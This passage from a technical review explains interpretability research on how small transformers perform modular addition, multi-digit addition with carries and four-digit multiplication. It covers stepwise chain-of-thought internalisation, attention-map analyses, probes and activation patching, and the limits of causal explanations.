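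McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these networks differ less than they appear to. They looked at the neurons instead of the embeddings, in networks with one to four layers, and found that waves of a few frequencies described most of the neurons well. In their view, clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and a few frequencies combined identify one candidate. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using geometry.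 It shows that the midpoints used by a pizza network are a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use in full.

Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues describe what the networks have in common. The difference that Zhong and colleagues found still matters for predicting errors, because a pizza network with too few circles fails on nearly opposite inputs and a clock network does not. Accuracy of 100% on the whole table is not enough to tell which procedure a network used.

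### Ordinary addition and long carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit sums. The answers were in ordinary order, so the network had to produce the leading digit first. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, too few for memorisation to explain the network's success.

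They divided the work in each column into three subtasks:

- **Base Add:** the last digit of the column's sum, ignoring any carry from the right.
- **Make Carry:** whether the column's two digits sum to 10 or more.
- **Make Sum 9:** whether they sum to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right would pass through to the next column.

To produce the thousands digit, one head performs Base Add on the thousands column. Another checks whether the hundreds column makes a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third checks whether the tens column makes a carry. Disabling the Base Add head raised the loss on problems without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP then looks up the answer among the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations of the heads' results, though they did not test this directly. Qiu and colleagues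 found that the heads in another one-layer transformer divide the task in the same way.

This procedure computes each digit from only three columns. It handles 45 + 55 = 100, where a carry passes through one column that sums to 9, but fails on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two. The leading 1 in 1000 depends on the units column, which is outside the three columns the network uses for that digit.

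This failure rarely appears in tests on random problems. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten and to 10 or more 45% of the time. A carry therefore passes through two or more columns in only about 1.3% of random five-digit sums, so a rule that looks at three columns should get about 98.7% of them right. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reproduced the one-layer network and counted 12,621 errors in a million problems, or 1.26%. This is close to the predicted rate, so the network had a definite and mostly correct procedure.

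Training the one-layer network on more long carries did not lower its loss, so Quirke and colleagues had to add a second layer as well. They trained the two-layer networks on enriched data, in which 60% of examples came from known hard cases, such as sums with digits altered so that several columns added up to 9. Without this enrichment, the deepest chains of carries occur in only about three in 10,000 ten-digit sums. With both changes, a network trained on five-digit addition made no errors in a million problems.

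The improved procedure gives each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U (uncertain) if its digits sum to 9. It combines two neighbouring values by keeping the left one unless that is U, in which case it takes the right one. For 445 + 555, the columns from left to right are U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the last gives 1, so the leftmost column produces a carry and the answer starts with 1. The units column is never uncertain because nothing can carry into it, so the final result is always 0 or 1.

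This rule works for any number of columns. Quirke and colleagues wrote it as a program, which added a million pairs of numbers without a mistake. Each network, however, was trained and tested at a single length. The 13-digit network made one error in a million additions, the 14-digit network 199 and the 15-digit network ten.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors per million problems. Of these, 27 could add, and in each one an automated search found all the parts that the procedure requires, in a workable order, although different heads did the same job in different networks. Because such a search can succeed too easily, they also tested whether the parts were enough to do the arithmetic. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components at particular positions and replaced the rest with their average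 activity. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it lost all of it when they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead.

In four of the networks, Quirke and colleagues also used activation patching to change only the carry that decides an answer digit. That digit changed as predicted, and similar patches that left the carry unchanged had no effect. Several heads deliver the same carry, so disabling one changes little. They could not establish whether any single head picks out the column that settles an uncertain carry chain.

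The number of examples a network needs also depends on how far carries travel. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and to triple odd numbers and add one, with the numbers written in different bases. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit, because the incoming carry is never large enough to change it. In base 8, the incoming carry sometimes does change it. For example, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, which carries 1, but an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, which carries 2.

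The network needed about 400 training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8 to reach 90% accuracy on unseen numbers, even though numbers are longer in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted this order before training. With slightly too few examples, the base 8 network made most of its mistakes on odd numbers, and its accuracy on these fell as the chain of digits that could pass on a carry got longer. The long delay typical of grokking appeared only when the training set had few distinct numbers.

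### Four-digit multiplication with spaces between the digits

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau found that putting a space between neighbouring digits lets a network learn four-digit multiplication from answers alone. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million problems, padding operands to four digits and products to eight. With the spaces, the best network got 89% of products entirely right, and two others trained from different random starting weights got 80% and 78%. Without the spaces, the one network they trained got 1%.

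A single run is normally weak evidence of failure, but the networks of Bai and colleagues, also trained without spaces, did no better. The training problems cannot explain the difference, because both formats used a million examples. Shen and colleagues succeeded without spaces by changing the format and the mix of problems in other ways, so spaces are not essential.

Satariyan and colleagues also changed the mix of training problems. Random four-digit products rarely have carries into only a few columns or into nearly all of them, too rarely to give enough practice on those cases. They therefore adjusted the sampling until every possible number of columns with a nonzero incoming carry, from zero to seven, was well represented. This serves a similar purpose to the added carry chains in the addition experiments. They did not report how much the change contributed by itself.

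A likely reason spaces help is that a transformer predicts each token from the hidden state at the position before it. Without spaces, the network must compute the next answer digit at the same position that holds the current one. Adding a space before each digit provides a position with no digit to represent, which Satariyan and colleagues call that digit's prediction slot. But the spaces also roughly double the number of positions at which the network can compute, and they may make it easier to match up columns. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

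The network learned the lowest and highest digits of the answer first, then the next pair inward, and the two middle digits last. Without spaces, the middle digits never became accurate. A network with a moderate overall score was therefore almost always right at some positions but still got others wrong.

#### The carry as an angle

Inside the network with spaces, the ten digits lie on a circle, as the numbers do in many networks trained on modular addition. Bai and colleagues found a related shape, a pentagonal prism, in their own multiplication network. Satariyan and colleagues also looked at carries, by collecting the hidden states at the prediction slot for column 3, the thousands digit, and reducing them to two dimensions. After block 3, the fourth of the six layers, the states formed a ring on which the incoming carry, from 0 to 30, determined the angle. After the last layer they were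 grouped by answer digit instead, which suggests that the network had by then turned the carry into a digit.

The ring, like a probe's success, is only a correlation. Some quantities are easy to read even from an untrained network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 8 just as well from random weights as from trained ones, because that remainder is the number's last digit in base 8. A carry into column 3 is harder to obtain, since it depends on six digits of the question.

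Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network relies on the carry in the prediction slot. They paired target problems in which the carry into column 3 was 10 with source problems in which it was 5, matching the column sums within each pair as closely as possible. Suppose both column sums are 48. The target's answer digit is then 8 (48 + 10 = 58), and the source's is 3 (48 + 5 = 53). If the prediction slot holds the carry, copying its state from the source into the target should change the target's digit from 8 to 3.

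| Patch at the column 3 slot | Share of digits that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| After block 0 or 1 | No more than 0.11 |
| After block 2 | 0.46 |
| After block 3 | 0.67 |
| After block 4 | 0.84 |

From block 2 onwards, patching any other position had almost no effect. A patch after the last block, block 5, would change the digit whatever the mechanism, because the network computes its output directly from that state. The earlier patches are more informative, since later layers could still have taken the original carry from other positions. Matching the column sums also mattered. In a similar test on column 4, with patches at every layer, the digit changed as predicted in 85% to 95% of matched pairs, compared with about 10% when the researchers copied in an average over unmatched problems.

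Satariyan and colleagues repeated the test with other differences between the two carries. In column 3, the answer digit shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases, and columns 1, 2 and 7 gave similar results. In columns 4 to 6 the shift was only partial. The network writes the highest digit first, so it fills the slot for column 5 just before the slot for column 4, and the carry for column 4 appeared first at column 5's slot. Patching that slot after blocks 2 and 3 changed the column 4 digit in 36% to 39% of cases. Patching column 4's own slot had no effect until after block 4, and then worked in only 15% of cases. The network seems to compute some carries at one slot and move them to another, but the researchers did not identify the attention heads that move them.

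Most of the remaining errors were in the two middle digits, and nearly all were off by one. This is consistent with a carry estimate that is one too high or too low, or with a small error in the angle that represents the answer digit, since consecutive digits are next to each other on the circle.

The patching results are consistent with the slot holding either the carry alone or the running column total. In the example, copying a carry of 5 and copying a total of 53 both produce a 3. A pair with different column sums could show which one the slot holds. If the source had a column sum of 41 and a carry of 5, copying the carry into the target would give 48 + 5 = 53 and a digit of 3, whereas copying the source's total of 46 would give a 6. The order of the states around the ring suggests that the slot holds the carry, but this evidence is only a correlation from one network.

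All these results come from operands padded to four digits, and Satariyan and colleagues did not test longer ones.

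## Multiplication learned by removing written steps

Bai and colleagues taught their two-layer network four-digit multiplication with a method from Deng and colleagues, who had used it to train GPT-2 Small on operands of up to nine digits.

### An earlier method: predicting a teacher's hidden states

Deng and Shieber, with four other researchers, had first tried a more complicated approach that uses three networks, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. A teacher network learns to write out the steps before its answer, producing a hidden state at every layer for each step token. The researchers keep one state per layer, along a diagonal from the first layer at the first step token to the last layer at a much later one. A student network receives these states in place of its own right after the question, and learns to produce the answer from them.

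Running the teacher at test time would require writing out the steps, so a third network, the emulator, learns to predict the selected states from the question alone. Its training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's states. The researchers then join the emulator to the student and train the two together on questions and answers.

GPT-2 Small trained with this method solved 97% of four-digit problems but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12, solved 96% of each. Trained on answers alone, GPT-2 Medium solved 76% of four-digit problems and 2% of five-digit ones, while the 36-layer GPT-2 Large solved 34% and 1%.

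GPT-2 Small reached 95% at five digits through stepwise internalisation, so it has enough layers for the calculation, although *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* had suggested it might not. A more likely cause of that paper's weaker five-digit result is that its method passes all the intermediate work through a single position, the last one in the question. Stepwise internalisation lets the network spread the work over every position in the question.

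The earlier experiments also suggest that a network may not keep the procedure it was taught. On word problems, the emulator's predictions could at first be translated into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After joint training on answers, accuracy rose from 9.4% to 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense. Stepwise internalisation also ends with training on answers alone, so its networks may also stop using the written method.

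### Deleting the steps from the front

Stepwise internalisation needs only one network. Let z_1 to z_m be the step tokens, and let s(t) be the number deleted by training step t. Deng and colleagues minimise:

−log P(y, z_(s(t)+1), …, z_m | x)

The number deleted rises steadily from zero:

s(t) = the whole-number part of Δ × t / T

For multiplication, Deng and colleagues set Δ, the number of tokens removed per pass through the data, to 8. T, the number of training steps in one pass, is 25,250 (808,000 examples in batches of 32), so the network has about 3,150 steps to adapt to each removed token.

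The six step tokens for 12 × 34 disappear as follows, with all numbers written units digit first.

| Stage | Question | Steps still written | Answer | Part of the working no longer written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | None |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | The units digit of 48 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the plus sign |
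| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the units digit of 360 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 | 48 and the last two digits of 360 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | None | 8 0 4 | 48 and 360 |

At stage 3, the network still writes 360 but has to add it to 48, which it has not written. By stage 6, it has to produce the answer directly from the question.

Longer problems also include running totals. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code page for the method, gives the example 3719 × 3349. In ordinary digit order, its steps are:

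33471 + 148760 (182231) + 1115700 (1297931) + 11157000

The numbers outside the brackets are 3719 multiplied by 9, 40, 300 and 3000, and each number in brackets is the total so far. Together with the plus signs and brackets, they make 46 tokens. After the first 12 are removed, the network must produce 182231, which is 3719 × 49, without writing either of the rows that add up to it. After 28 are removed, it must do the same for 1297931, which is 3719 × 349. It has to multiply by all four digits at once only after all 46 are removed.

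As steps are deleted, the network therefore progresses from one-digit multipliers to two, three and finally four digits. This resembles the use of easier problems that helped Shen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues succeed with final-answer training. It may be part of why the method works, but no experiment has separated this effect from the others.

### Keeping the training stable

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and Deng and colleagues found that this could ruin the training. They use two techniques to prevent it.

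The first concerns the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Deng and colleagues use AdamW, which scales each change using a running record of past gradients. After they remove a token, this record still reflects the previous task, so they erase it at each removal.

They also sometimes delete extra tokens, so the network occasionally trains on the next stage before it begins. They call this removal smoothing. The number of extra tokens, o, is random, with probability proportional to exp(−λo) and λ set to 4. About 98% of the time o is zero, and in most of the remaining cases it is one.

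Deng and colleagues tested these choices on seven-digit multiplication by changing one at a time and tracking accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Version | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fell briefly to zero, then recovered |
| No removal smoothing | Fell to zero after about 50 deletions and did not recover |
| No optimiser reset | Fell to zero after about 100 deletions and did not recover |
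| Deleting from the end of the steps | Much worse than the full method |
| Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 | Training failed to converge |

Deng and colleagues suspect that deleting steps from the front works better because the network can compute the early steps while it reads the question, spreading them over many positions. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so if the later steps are deleted first, the network has to compute them in the few positions between the last remaining step and the answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by looking inside the network.

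The deletions also move the answer closer to the question. In another variant, Deng and colleagues kept each token's original position number, so the answer always appeared to start in the same place. Training became more stable, but final accuracy was about the same, and they left this variant out of the main experiments.

The result also depends partly on chance. Deng and colleagues trained on nine-digit multiplication twice with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. One run solved the task after all the steps had been removed, and the other failed. They present this as a danger of removing tokens too quickly, but both runs removed 8 tokens per pass, the same rate as in their main results.

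The failed run makes the comparison of versions harder to interpret, because each altered version is shown as a single training curve and some of the failures could be due to an unlucky seed. The evidence that every ingredient is necessary is therefore weaker than the evidence that the full method can work.

### The cost of gradual removal

At 8 tokens per pass through the data, removing the 46 step tokens of a four-digit problem takes about six passes (46 / 8 = 5.75). Removing the 246 step tokens of a nine-digit problem takes about 31.

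The written steps for multiplying two k-digit numbers take 3k² + k − 6 tokens, counting the rows, running totals, plus signs and brackets. This formula matches all four token counts that Deng and colleagues report. Doubling the digits therefore roughly quadruples the passes needed to remove the steps. Deng and colleagues call this growth exponential when they discuss the method's limitations, but by their own counts it is quadratic.

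Training can also continue after all the written steps have been removed. For four-digit multiplication, Bai and colleagues removed 8 tokens of the steps on each pass through the training data. Their network's loss settled after 13 passes, so roughly half the training used only questions and answers.

Removing more tokens at a time would take less computation, but the failure at 16 tokens per pass suggests that this is risky. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing steps in blocks that match the structure of the calculation, which would take four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove them one at a time. The paper studies parity, a much simpler task than multiplication, and no one has shown that removing steps in blocks also works for multiplication.

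### Accuracy and speed

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 1,000 problems at each length. The table gives the exact-match accuracy for each training method and the number of passes needed to remove the steps.

| Operands | Step tokens | Passes to remove them | Answers only | Earlier teacher method | Stepwise internalisation | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 5.75 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
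| 5 × 5 | 74 | 9.25 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 18.5 | 0% | Not tested | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 30.75 | 0% | Not tested | 99% | 100% |

Accuracy is unexpectedly higher at nine digits than at five or seven. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the choice of test problems, because the seed mattered a lot at nine digits and the gap between 95% and 99% is too large to be chance with 1,000 problems. *Internalize CoT Step by Step* lists 100% for five digits instead of 95%, which also suggests that the exact figure depends on the run.

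The comparison with training on answers only is strong evidence that the written steps helped. The network, the number of examples and the final format were the same, but accuracy at nine digits was zero after training on answers only and 99% after training with written steps that were later removed.

The network has 12 layers, but the written working for a nine-digit product has 246 tokens, so the network cannot be carrying out that procedure one token at a time. It must do much of the calculation in parallel, across layers and positions, and has probably learned a method that needs few sequential steps. Bai and colleagues later examined how their smaller network multiplies four-digit numbers.

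With stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 Small multiplied four-digit numbers about six times faster than when it wrote out the steps, and nine-digit numbers about 11 times faster. The teacher method was about two-thirds as fast as answering directly, because it also has to run the emulator.

#### Eleven digits

At 11 × 11 digits, where the formula above gives 368 step tokens, accuracy fell to zero with all the steps removed. In *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, a version that still wrote some of its steps got 74% of problems right and ran about four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

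Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity. They did not train a larger network at this length, so the removal schedule or an unlucky run could also be the cause. Changing how the steps are written made no difference. When the steps added the rows in pairs, then the resulting totals in pairs, and so on, instead of keeping one running total, the network reached 95% at nine digits and again failed at eleven.

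Shen and colleagues' network of the same size learned to multiply longer operands than this through final-answer training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the result but point out that that approach is specific to arithmetic, whereas theirs needs no special mix of easy and hard problems and can in principle be used for any task with written steps. Removing steps clearly works better than final-answer training when all the training problems have the same length.

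### Word problems

Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They trained on about 378,000 problems, most generated by GPT-4, and compared four models.

| Model | Answers only | Stepwise internalisation | Steps written out | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
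| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

The last column shows how far stepwise internalisation moved each model from its answers-only score towards its score with written steps. Every model still scored higher with written steps, and Phi-3 gained very little from internalisation. The larger models did not close more of the gap than the smaller ones.

A typical GSM8K problem has only about 20 step tokens, fewer than half as many as a four-digit product, so the length of the working cannot be the main obstacle. One likely difference is that multiplication always uses the same operations in the same order, so a network can learn one fixed parallel calculation for four-digit products. No single calculation will solve every word problem, because the model has to work out which operations each one needs. The larger models may also have had too little training,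 since every run stopped after 24 hours on one processor or 200 passes through the training data, whichever came first.

### No test on longer operands

Each multiplication score comes from a separate network, which Deng and colleagues trained and tested at a single length. The scores therefore don't show how the nine-digit network, which reached 99%, would do with ten digits, or how the four-digit network would do with five.

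*Internalize CoT Step by Step* describes a public demonstration that uses a single network for operands of different lengths. The network was trained on a mixture of lengths, so correct answers within that range would not show that it can handle longer operands. The code page also supplies training data for operands of up to 20 digits, again with a separate set for each length.

No later study appears to have tested a multiplication network trained by stepwise internalisation on longer operands. Bai and colleagues used four-digit operands throughout. The closest evidence comes from Tsilivis and colleagues, who studied a different task, tracking a changing state, and found that accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as they removed more steps. That test changed the mix of inputs but not their length.

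Results from networks trained on answers alone suggest that training at a single length prepares a network poorly to multiply longer numbers. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, a network trained only on two-digit problems got 99.4% of them right, but 80% of one-digit problems and 0.1% of three-digit problems. A network trained by removing steps would face many of the same difficulties. For example, a five-digit operand puts the multiplication sign where the four-digit network's training problems always had a digit.

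Networks that keep writing their steps have done better on longer numbers, at least when one operand stays short. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports that a network trained on first operands of up to 50 digits could multiply 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers. But Deng and colleagues tested their networks only at the trained length, both with and without written steps. If their networks failed on longer operands after the steps were removed, the removal might not be the cause, because the same networks might already have failed while writing the steps.

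## Inside the network that learned four-digit multiplication from removed steps

Bai and colleagues trained two networks with the same small architecture on the same problems. The network trained on answers alone got about 1% of products right, while the one trained with removed steps got all 1,000 held-out products right, so its true error rate is probably below 0.3%. The smallest architecture for which removing steps worked had two layers of four attention heads each, and four-digit operands were the simplest case in which only that method succeeded.

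They then compared the internals of the two networks. Because the architecture, problems and final format were the same, any systematic difference should come from the removed steps. However, they analysed only one network of each kind, so some details may be specific to a single training run.

### Changing one operand digit

In the first test, Bai and colleagues replaced one operand digit at random. The digits a_i and b_i can affect only column i and the columns above it, and they matter most in the columns where their partial products fall. In the network trained with removed steps, the scores changed in this pattern, including in the middle columns, where the answer-trained network had failed the same test.

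This test changes the input directly, so it gives causal evidence that an answer digit depends on an operand digit, but it doesn't show the path between them. For a network that is always right, the result also follows largely from its accuracy. Changing 8331 × 5015 to 8332 × 5015 changes the column 3 digit from 9 to 4, so a network that solves both problems has to output a different digit there. The test is more useful for the failing network, because accuracy alone doesn't show which operand digits that network fails to use.

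### Reading the running column value

Bai and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the running column value, v_k, from the second layer's hidden state after the attention heads and before the MLP. In columns 2 to 6, the probes' errors were much lower for the network trained with removed steps than for the one trained on final answers.

Correct answers do not guarantee this result. Each answer digit is only the last digit of v_k, so a network could in principle give 9 for column 3 without any state that distinguishes 49 from 19. The answer-trained network serves as a control. The probes had the same form in both networks, so their flexibility cannot explain why one set did so much better.

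The result is a correlation. It is consistent with attention gathering the running value and the last MLP converting it to a digit, but the probe does not test whether the MLP uses the value. The probe is also approximate. An estimate that is off by one gives the wrong answer digit, so producing the right digit takes more precision than a low average error implies.

### Storing pairs of digits and fetching them later

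The attention maps suggest how the network brings the right digits together. Once digits from both operands have appeared, each first-layer head attends to only one pair of digits, one from each operand. The head adds information about this pair to the hidden state at the current position, so later positions can attend to it. When the network produces an answer digit, the second-layer heads attend to the positions that store the pairs needed for that column. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products.

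Their example is c_2, the hundreds digit, for which two second-layer heads do most of the retrieval. Head 3 attends to the positions of b_0, b_2 and c_1, and head 4 attends to those of b_3, c_0 and a symbol separating the question from the answer. The table shows what three of these positions would contribute for 8331 × 5015.

| Position | Pairs the first layer attends to there | Their products | Read by |
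|---|---|---|---|
| b_0 | a_2 and b_0 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Head 3 |
| b_2 | a_1 and b_1, a_0 and b_2 | 3 × 1 = 3, 1 × 0 = 0 | Head 3 |
| c_0 | a_1 and b_0, a_0 and b_1 | 3 × 5 = 15, 1 × 1 = 1 | Head 4 |

The first two rows contain the three partial products of column 2, which add up to 18. The last row contains those of column 1, which add up to 16 and carry 1. The total is 19, so the answer digit is 9. Bai and colleagues report similar trees of attention in the maps for all eight answer digits.

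This arrangement differs from the written steps used in training, which multiplied the whole first operand by one digit of the second at a time and kept a running total. The attention maps instead group pairs by column, and the first layer collects them without depending on a running total. If this reading is right, training with removed steps led to a shallow parallel solution rather than just a compressed version of the written procedure.

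No pair in the table supplies the lowest partial product, a_0 × b_0, which can change the carry into column 2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network reuses a_0 and b_0 from positions where it fetched them for other pairs, or that head 3 picks up a_0 through a faint attention weight. They call the term's role relatively minor, but it changes that carry, and therefore c_2, in about 16% of random problems. A network with a perfect score must get this information, but the maps do not establish how.

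Attention maps show where a head reads, but not what it copies or whether the answer depends on it. The second layer is especially hard to interpret because each position already holds a mixture of its own token and whatever the first layer added. The storage account fits the maps well, but looking at attention maps does not test it the way intervening on the model would.

### Sums of digit vectors

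Bai and colleagues also examined the form in which the first-layer heads store a pair. If a head gives a share α of its attention to a_i and the rest to b_j, its output is approximately:

α × A_i + (1 − α) × B_j

Here A_i and B_j are the vectors the head produces from the two digits. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are 100 possible outputs. These outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set obtained by adding every member of one set to every member of another. For example, the Minkowski sum of {0, 10, 20} and {1, 2} is {1, 2, 11, 12, 21, 22}.

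That small example has the nested structure that Bai and colleagues found. When they reduced the head outputs to three dimensions, the points fell into clusters, one for each value of one digit. Within each cluster, the values of the other digit formed a smaller copy of the overall shape. With attention shares of 80% and 20%, the small copies would be a quarter the size of the large pattern.

Much of this follows from how attention works. Any head that splits its attention between two digits in fixed proportions produces such a sum, whether or not the network later multiplies them. The geometry therefore adds little evidence beyond the attention maps.

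The sum of the digit vectors for 3 and 5 identifies the pair but isn't their product, so some later part of the network, perhaps the first layer's MLP, has to turn the pair into a contribution of 15. Bai and colleagues call the stored quantities partial products, but their evidence directly supports only stored pairs of digits, and the number 15 may never appear separately in the network.

### Digits on a pentagonal prism

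At the end of the second layer, just before the network outputs c_2, the hidden states for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. The even digits lie on one pentagon and the odd digits on a parallel one, with digits that differ by 5 at matching corners. The order around the even pentagon is 0, 4, 8, 2, 6. A digit's position therefore shows whether it is even or odd and its remainder after division by 5, which together identify it.

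The prism is another example of the Fourier features found in networks that do modular addition. Bai and colleagues fitted six terms to each set of ten values, one per digit: a constant, a cosine and sine that repeat every ten digits, a cosine and sine that repeat every five, and a term that alternates between even and odd. These terms explained a median of 84% of the variation in the digit embeddings, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP and 99% in the final hidden states.

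Even for ten random numbers, the five terms other than the constant would explain about 0.56 of the variation on average. Compared with that baseline, the fit to the final hidden states is very close, while the 0.84 fit to the embeddings is less impressive than it looks. Bai and colleagues also report perfect fits after adding the remaining frequencies, but these are guaranteed, because the full set has ten terms and can match any ten numbers exactly.

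Bai and colleagues report no such fits for the answer-trained network, only that a three-dimensional plot of its hidden states had no obvious pattern. That plot was also for c_2, a digit the network did eventually learn, apparently without a visible prism. The prism may therefore be convenient for representing digits but not necessary for getting them right. The evidence for it is descriptive, because Bai and colleagues did not test whether removing any of the waves lowered accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

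### The network trained on the running value

The study's third network, trained with the running column value as an extra target, had a similar attention pattern. It also had a second-layer head that attended to all the operand digits up to the current column. Bai and colleagues based this comparison on attention maps alone.

This network never saw written steps, so two different kinds of help during training led to a similar pattern of attention. This suggests that the pattern suits the task and the architecture and does not depend on the particular working used in training. Bai and colleagues caution that the two mechanisms are similar but not necessarily the same.

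The University of Chicago's article about the research, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, describes the extra head as tracking all the necessary digit pairs at once. The maps show only that the head attends to all the necessary digits, not that it tracks which digits are paired with each other.

### The experiment that would test the stored pairs

Bai and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering of the network. They did not trace how the network turns pairs into products, adds the products, obtains the carry or converts the running value into a digit. They also did not use activation patching, which could show directly whether the network relies on the stored pairs.

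Such a test could use 8331 × 5015 and 8391 × 5015, which differ only in a_1. Both products end in 65, so the network has written the same two digits in both runs when it reaches c_2. Researchers could copy the first layer's output at the position of b_2 from the 8391 run into the 8331 run. If that position supplies a_1 × b_1, this partial product should rise from 3 to 9 and the running value from 19 to 25, changing c_2 from 9 to 5.

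The correct c_2 for 8391 × 5015 is 8, because a_1 also raises the carry from column 1. A result of 5 would be strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because 5 is the wrong digit for both problems. A result of 9 would be harder to interpret, because the network might store the same pair at two positions, as the maps suggest it does for at least a_0 and b_1.

Bai and colleagues also report no test of the four-digit network on longer operands. The mechanism they propose from its attention maps gives some reason to expect failure, because the network appears to store particular digit pairs at particular positions in a fixed layout. Two five-digit operands have 25 partial products instead of 16, and the network did not learn positions for storing the additional nine.

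### Information a network holds but may not use

Finding a quantity inside a network does not by itself show what role it plays. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. For example, if a state represents the running value and wrongly holds 48 instead of 49, the network should write 8. The probes for v_k test only the first condition.

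Interventions can address the second, but they can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. They trained a linear map to find a direction in the hidden states that controls the carry from the units column. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the direction controls the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

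Swapping values along one direction worked well, but that direction did not appear to be part of the model's method of adding. The map had combined two separate directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifted the answer by ten. Swapping values along the combined direction made the first appear to control the second, although the model does not normally connect them.

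Two further results support this interpretation. Removing the two-dimensional space that contained both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could use the same carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop does not prove the space is unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

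This problem arises when researchers train a map to make an intervention succeed. The proposed test of the stored pairs copies a whole hidden state from one real problem to another without training a map, so it cannot succeed merely because a map has joined two unrelated directions. However, it is less precise about which part of the state matters.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass even thorough testing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every valid explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has several equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

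The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They then started from two candidate formulas and searched for neurons whose values responded to interventions exactly as the formula's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

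When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as the same network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Multiplication is much harder than XOR, so it may allow fewer interpretations, but no one has counted them for a multiplication network.

The account of c_2 contains an example of this ambiguity. The network could work out the carry from column 1 and add it to column 2, giving 18 + 1 = 19, or it could add scaled sums, giving 18 + 16/10 + 5/100 = 19.65, and take the whole-number part. Both methods need the same pairs of digits and produce the same running value, so neither the attention maps nor the probes can distinguish the two.

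Méloux and colleagues say that having several explanations is a problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network learned, although the explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling it. Choosing the simplest did not single out one explanation in these experiments. They suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, and combining several kinds of test. They also acknowledge that their tiny networks differ greatly from large language models.

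### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

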